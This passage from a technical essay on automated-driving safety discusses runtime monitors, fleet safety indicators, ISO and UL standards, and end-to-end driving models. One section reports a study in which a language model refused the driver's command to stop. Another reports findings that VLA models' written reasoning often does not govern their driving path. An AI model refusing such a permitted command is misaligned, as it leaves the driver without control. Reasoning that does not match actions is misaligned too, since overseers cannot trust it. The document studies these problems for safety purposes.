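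The experiment shows that the monitor can detect most violations of its own rule, but not that it prevents crashes. Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the rule, whether or not a collision would have followed, and they don't report whether the alarms left enough time to stop. The 30-metre limit would often be too short. Even if the alarm came the moment a pedestrian was 30 metres away, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed above could stop in time only if it was travelling at about 47 km/h or less. If the monitor needed half a second to confirm a violation, that maximum speed would fall to 41 km/h.

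### What the monitor cannot notice

In both runs that FAME missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian "statue". That rule works in a simulator, which stores what each object really is, but a car on the road can identify a pedestrian only through its own sensors and networks.

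More broadly, a rule of this form cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. "If the object is a pedestrian, the confidence must be high" is true whenever the object list contains no pedestrian. If someone steps out from behind a van into the glare and the detector never reports them, the monitor finds no violation. FAME caught the pedestrian in the low sun only because the detector had detected them before the turn. Comparison with a lidar would help if the lidar reported the person, but if no sensor channel reports an object, the monitor has nothing to compare.

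For the same reason, we should be cautious about Yang and Wang's suggestion that such a monitor could serve as an independent safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor runs separate code, but this rule depends on the detector's output.

The monitor's error rates also need evidence. A monitor that catches 29 of 31 failures has a catch rate of 94%, but at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be as high as 21%. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, a team would have to test it on about 300 failures, and it would have to catch them all. If the detector fails dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 failures on the road would take about three million encounters, so the team would have to induce most of them artificially.

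The absence of false alarms is similarly weak evidence. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If each run represented one minute of driving, that would be about two needless interventions an hour. The runs also took place in ordinary conditions, and a detector's confidence is more likely to fluctuate harmlessly in rain.

If a team uses a second neural network as the monitor, for instance to recognise unfamiliar images, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to that network too, because the document's introduction explicitly includes AI used as a safety mechanism.

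### Learning that the safety case was wrong

A monitor protects one car at one moment, but the developer has to look at the whole fleet over time to find out whether the safety case still holds. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measurement such as "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" becomes an SPI only once the team has worked out how many misses the car can tolerate, given its other sensors.

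An SPI violation does not necessarily require an individual car to do anything. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. Koopman and Kane point out that when a car has such an incident, it may be the one the safety case allows. Only the fleet's record can show whether these incidents happen too often.

Collisions are a lagging indicator because they reveal a problem after it has done harm, while late detections are a leading indicator that can reveal it earlier. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), which maps the relevant clauses, reports that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends checking predictions from leading indicators against later results from lagging ones. If late detections stay rare while collisions rise,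 late detections are a poor leading indicator of those collisions.

### One indicator for pedestrians

The city car needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Its safety case might claim that, at this speed, at most one pedestrian in 1,000 first appears on the object list when less than 33 metres away, not counting people who were hidden until then. The indicator would be the share of pedestrians detected this late.

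The fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a week in these conditions, so the claim allows about ten late detections. The weekly count will vary by chance, so the team sets the alarm at 20. If late detections are independent, a detector at the permitted rate would trigger the alarm in about one week in 290, and one with three times that rate would trigger it in 98% of weeks. But a detector only 50% worse than claimed would trigger it in one week in eight, so the team would typically need two months to notice.

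The indicator has a serious flaw if the car calculates it from its own object list, because that list omits every pedestrian the detector never reports. If the detector reports ten pedestrians late and misses another 30 entirely, the share of late detections is still 0.1%. The indicator would even improve if the detector got worse and entirely missed people it used to report late.

The developer therefore needs a second source of ground truth. Annotators can find a pedestrian who is plainly visible at 10 metres in a recording, then trace them back to the moment the detector should have reported them. This works only if the fleet also sends in randomly chosen recordings. If cars upload data only when a monitor raises an alarm, the annotators will never see the pedestrians that both the detector and the monitor missed.

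Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, avoided this difficulty by working in a simulator. They tested a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. It had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests, which supported the claim that it performed well enough. During the simulated drives, a frame counted as a violation if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance. For each window of ten frames, with *r* good frames and *s* violations, they calculated

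belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 83% and an uncertainty of 17%. If two of the ten contain violations, belief falls to 67% and disbelief rises to 17%. The method then combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim, so good windows raise that confidence gradually and violations lower it immediately.

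Their published rule, however, counts a frame without any cones as a good frame. An hour on an empty motorway would therefore strengthen the claim that the network detects cones. The pedestrian indicator avoids this problem by counting encounters with people rather than frames.

The pedestrian indicator can still miss a problem that affects a small group. If 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector reports 8 of them late, the weekly total rises from 10 to 18 and stays below the alarm threshold. The developer needs a separate indicator for wheelchair users, with data collected over a longer period.

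### What a breach obliges the developer to do

Suppose the weekly count reaches 26. In the argument that Ratiu and colleagues derive from UL 4600, the developer has to find the root cause, reassess the risk and respond before the problem leads to losses. The developer can lower the cars' speed, use a geofence to keep them out of certain areas or, in the extreme case, ground the fleet. A temporary speed limit, like the one in the low-sun example, would reduce the risk while engineers look for the cause.

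Sometimes the threshold is wrong and the car is fine. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* expects this particularly in early service, and distinguishes recalibrating an assumption from changing the system or the structure of the argument. If brake tests showed that the car reliably brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 5, it would need only 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and the team could justify a shorter distance. But if the team wanted to raise the permitted share from 0.1% to 0.3% because the fleet had exceeded it, they would have to recalculate the risk and show that it is still acceptable, because the collision estimate depends on that share.

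A safety claim can be false even if its indicator stays below the threshold, so Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a collision occurs and none of the indicators further down in the safety case had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is incomplete.

ISO's documents describe a similar cycle. The headings of clause 13 in ISO 21448 cover topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the assurance argument, so a team has to reconsider its assumptions even without an alarm. For example, new types of vehicle may have become common since the last review without yet causing an incident.

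### Retraining and approving again

When the cause lies in the network, the steps are retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment, which ISO/PAS 8800 groups under a single heading. Recordings of late detections are valuable for retraining because they show where the network is weak. Training and test data must stay independent, so the team needs recordings of other pedestrians in similar conditions to test the retrained network.

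Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the version that produced them and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. Without that link, months of good data from the old network could hide a problem in the new one. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues call for an argument that the change is adequate, that the team implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes can be trusted. Working out how much of the old test mileage still counts is the statistical problem described earlier.

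All this takes time, but car software increasingly changes in small, frequent steps. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports on twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. Teams often check compliance after development, which is especially expensive for AI because a failed check can mean collecting new data and training again. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is across the industry, but they suggest that practice lags well behind the re-approval cycle in ISO/PAS 8800.

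### Who bears the cost of discovery?

One objection to field monitoring is that when developers learn about unknown triggering conditions from cars in traffic, other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Leading indicators reduce that risk but may not remove it. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a response may come too late to prevent losses. Waymo's second collision with the same towed pickup came within minutes of the first, too soon for any team to have found the root cause.

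One argument for learning from incidents after release is that no test programme can find every trigger beforehand. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* considers incidents inevitable in an environment that nobody can fully specify, and Koopman's 2024 slides ask what happens to a safety case if the environment is "unknowable in full". If so, manufacturers that refused to learn from incidents would have to either never deploy these cars or deploy them without repairing their remaining weaknesses.

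The reply is correct, but it justifies only the discoveries that reasonable testing could not have made. A developer who never tested with wheelchair users cannot call the late detection of a wheelchair user an unknown trigger. The reply also doesn't justify any particular fleet size. Suppose a hidden weakness appears once in a million miles, one appearance in ten injures somebody, and the developer needs 30 days after the first appearance to restrict the cars. In those 30 days, a hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day would encounter the weakness 0.6 times and injure 0.06 people, on average. Ten thousand cars would encounter it 60 times and injure six. Expanding the fleet slowly therefore limits the harm, even though the weakness is equally unknown at either fleet size.

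Developers can also find some problems without letting the new software drive. In "shadow mode", which Herd and Heinemann mention as one use for their method, a network processes the sensor data while a human or an older system controls the car. The team can count late detections while no one is relying on the network, but it can't see how people would have reacted to the new software's driving.

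The burden also falls unevenly, because the people most likely to expose a gap in the training data are those the data left out. A developer who accepts Koopman's constraint on how risk is distributed needs to run the most staged tests before release for the groups with the fewest examples in the training data, and to track separate indicators for each of those groups afterwards.

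## What happens to the analysis when there is no object list?

Engineers need an object list they can read to count late detections, derive a tolerable miss rate and prove that a following distance is safe. Some cars now drive without one. They use an end-to-end model, which is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and acceleration commands.

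Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the reasons in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He argued that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses information the planner may need, such as how uncertain a detection is, and that engineers struggle to write rules for trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a puddle or swerve briefly into an empty oncoming lane. He has a point about lost information. A detector without a suitable category may report nothing useful about a person in a dinosaur costume, but an end-to-end model could in principle still respond to how the person moves.

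Some end-to-end models also produce text. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, built on a language model that can process images, writes a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" before it produces a path. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes its reasoning. A second network uses this output to generate 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. NVIDIA reports a response time of 99 milliseconds in road tests, and up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path.

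### Who drives this way?

Developers differ in how much readable output they keep. The table draws on Elluswamy's later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026); Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026); and NVIDIA's description of its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

| Developer | Use on the road | Readable output besides the path | What the developer uses it for |
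|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Driverless taxis in three Texan cities, and self-driving software in 1.3 million cars | Objects, traffic lights, road edges and explanations | Debugging and training |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis, with over 200 million miles driven | Objects, their attributes and a road map | Driving, checking paths, simulation and training |
| NVIDIA with Mercedes-Benz | The CLA | Not described for the end-to-end part | A parallel conventional system adds safety limits |

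Waymo's components also exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Its system is therefore partly end-to-end, but it keeps objects that engineers can inspect. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as end-to-end developers but doesn't report which readable outputs they keep.

### What engineers can no longer separate

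Suppose the car that crossed the junction in low sun had used an end-to-end model. The recording would contain the camera images and a path across the junction. Engineers could not tell from these whether the model had missed the stop sign or had registered it and given it too little weight.

ISO 21448's chain of causes still works if we treat the whole network as one element, with the dangerous path itself as the output insufficiency. But the chain no longer includes the intermediate error that showed engineers which part to repair. For example, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a lidar detector passes enough of the cars in a scene on to the planner under each triggering condition. If the detector falls short, its supplier can adjust it, or the vehicle manufacturer can restrict the ODD or add a measure in tracking or planning.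 Without an object list, the supplier and manufacturer have no common output on which to set such a target.

Detection rates also no longer constrain the driving risk. Suppose an end-to-end car produces an object list for debugging, and the list omits the pedestrian in 10 of 10,000 encounters. A planner that relied on the list could not brake for those ten people. The end-to-end network might brake for all ten but drive at 50 others whom the list shows correctly, and the list's miss rate would still be 0.1%.

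A proof about the planner has the same problem, because the RSS theorem needs the gap to the car ahead and both speeds, but the network need not calculate that gap. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) instead proves limits on the steering command that the network produces from camera pixels. A program takes a range of possible images, such as a street in every strength of haze up to a limit, and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the steering command. The paper finds that checking only the tested conditions is not enough, because the worst steering error can occur at a strength between two that engineers tested.

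Like a proof of a detector's robustness, this proof can show that haze changes the steering only slightly, but it can't show that the steering was right in clear air. Such proofs are also rare. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed.

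### What still applies

Failing to brake for a pedestrian is hazardous no matter how the car reaches its decision. *What's Really Different with AI?* analyses the car's behaviour around a hidden pedestrian before considering which parts of the system are learned, so its analysis also applies to an end-to-end car. Analysts can apply guide words such as "late" to the path instead of the object list.

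Triggering conditions also remain useful without an object list. *When and How Severely* (2026), by NVIDIA employees, applies ISO 21448 to a driving VLA by adding noise and recording how much it takes for the model's path to leave a safe envelope, and how far the path then strays. The paper concludes that an ODD specification needs both figures for each scenario, because the scenarios in which the model tolerates the most noise are not those with the fewest severe failures. A developer who knew only the noise limits could restrict the car in the wrong places.

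Validation targets still apply, but meeting them takes more testing because an end-to-end car is a black box. In BMW's SIFAD example, testing three sensor channels separately took 1,000 trials, while testing the whole car as a black box would have taken about 100,000. Retraining also requires more new evidence, because it can change how the car weighs a risk as well as what it detects. If the planner were separate, a proof about it would still hold after perception was retrained.

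A UL 4600 safety case would still need the claim that the car responds safely to all road users. Evidence that the training data cover these people and that the car brakes for them in time would replace the branches on categories, detection and tracking. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends the control-loop analysis STPA to data collection, training and the network's internal layers, which helps developers look for causes. But developers would struggle to define a pass mark for a layer's values because those values have no agreed meaning.

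### A language model that refused to stop

Language models also raise the questions of whether they do what people want and whether they respond in time. Feakins, Habli and colleagues apply the ISO documents to both questions in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026). They study Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a spoken command into a script that controls the car.

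Their safety argument starts from one hazardous event, delayed steering, and has a branch for each of two causes. The first cause is value misalignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and human intentions for the system. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and training on human preferences. The second cause is response time, which they treat under ISO 21448.

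Feakins and colleagues call the current solutions incomplete. Many of the usual controls on machine learning do not fit a carmaker that buys a closed model, because it controls neither the model's data nor its training. The carmaker can specify values in written instructions to the model, but this is untested in safety-critical settings. It is also unclear how a monitor for misaligned behaviour would work. The argument about response time fails because the measurements do not support it.

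Four models each received 30 spoken commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds per response. Its slowest response took 4.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 64 metres. Gemini 3 Flash once took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request.

The models chose the same script as a simple keyword rule for 57% to 70% of commands. Feakins and colleagues rightly warn against reading this agreement as accuracy, because the rule's script for "Please speed up" was a lane change to the left.

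The delays are little evidence about models that turn images into paths, because speech recognition alone took more than a second on average and the four models are general-purpose ones that newer models have since overtaken. Alpamayo-R1's delay of 99 milliseconds suggests that the paper is too sweeping in calling reasoning models entirely unsuitable for cars. Waymo considers models that combine vision and language too slow for real-time control but uses them for hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals.

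The refusal is a more lasting problem. Even if a newer model obeyed all 30 commands, its true refusal rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Value alignment also matters for end-to-end cars that process no language. A network that learns its trade-offs from human drivers may also learn to roll through stop signs, as some of them do.

### Does the readable output control the car?

The simplest option is to have the network produce an object list as an extra output. Elluswamy argues that when the network outputs a wrong action, engineers can use such outputs to find what it failed to recognize. But in his 2025 talk he said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions". A safety case can treat an accurate list as evidence of safe driving only if the developer shows that the car's path depends on the same information.

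Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence for written reasoning in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning text of four VLA models while leaving the images unchanged, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how much further the path moved than it did after a harmless rewording, and compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras.

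In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%. These models needed some text, but its content had little effect. In Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, changes of meaning had a larger but still small share of the effect, 14% to 19%. Even so, the most effective edit moved the end of the path an average of 2.1 metres more than rewording did, which could be enough to hit a cyclist.

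Text can also match the path without controlling it. In 187 of 202 scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text named, but editing the text barely moved the path. A likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which can influence both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, but this result may exaggerate the mismatch because bends in the road also affect which side the path ends on. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car following the road moves 3.6 metres to the left over 60 metres, so a half-metre nudge to the right would still count as left.

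Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. Other studies point the same way:

- *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning hardly affected planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route reduced them sharply.
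- Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no significant correlation across models between answering questions about causes correctly and predicting the right path. They tested only ten driving models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers an explanation for some designs, in which the text and the path come from the same visual features but don't depend on each other.

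A separate checker is more promising because it can overrule the network. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If a checker measures positions and speeds itself, engineers can prove its rules and test its detector much as they would with an object list.

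As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on the network and the checker failing independently. Suppose the network proposes a path through a pedestrian in one of 10,000 encounters, and the checker misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together in one encounter in ten million. If 20% of the dangerous paths arise because a perception component shared with the checker missed the pedestrian, both happen together in about one encounter in 50,000.

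Waymo calls its validation layer separate, but the model that generates its paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo's posts do not explain how much perception the layer and the model share. It is also unclear how much perception NVIDIA's parallel system shares with its main one. Tesla's cars have two chips that run copies of the same networks and cross-check each other. This can catch a broken chip, which is a fault under ISO 26262, but if one copy misses a stop sign in low sun, the other will probably miss it too.

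A developer can also rely on crash records, which measure what the whole vehicle did and can be used even if no readable output controls the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports reductions of 82% to 92% in three kinds of crash over 170 million driverless miles, compared with average human drivers. This is strong evidence about common injuries but weaker about deaths, because showing that the cars match the US death rate under the zero-failure rule would take about 220 million miles without a death, all with the same software.

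Elluswamy reports that cars using Tesla's software are twice as safe as manually driven Teslas, based on more than 10 billion miles. For supervised cars, that figure measures the software and the driver together, so it cannot show how safe the software would be alone. Fleet totals also do not show whether the car endangers small groups such as wheelchair users, so a developer would still need staged tests for them.

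### What the revisions have announced

The published scopes of ISO's planned revisions do not mention end-to-end driving or language models, but both scopes are broad enough to include them. The scope of the new ISO 21448 still covers any car that relies on complex sensors and algorithms. ISO's new AI series addresses "AI errors", which could include a wrong path as well as a missed pedestrian. ISO has not published how developers would have to investigate such an error inside a single network.
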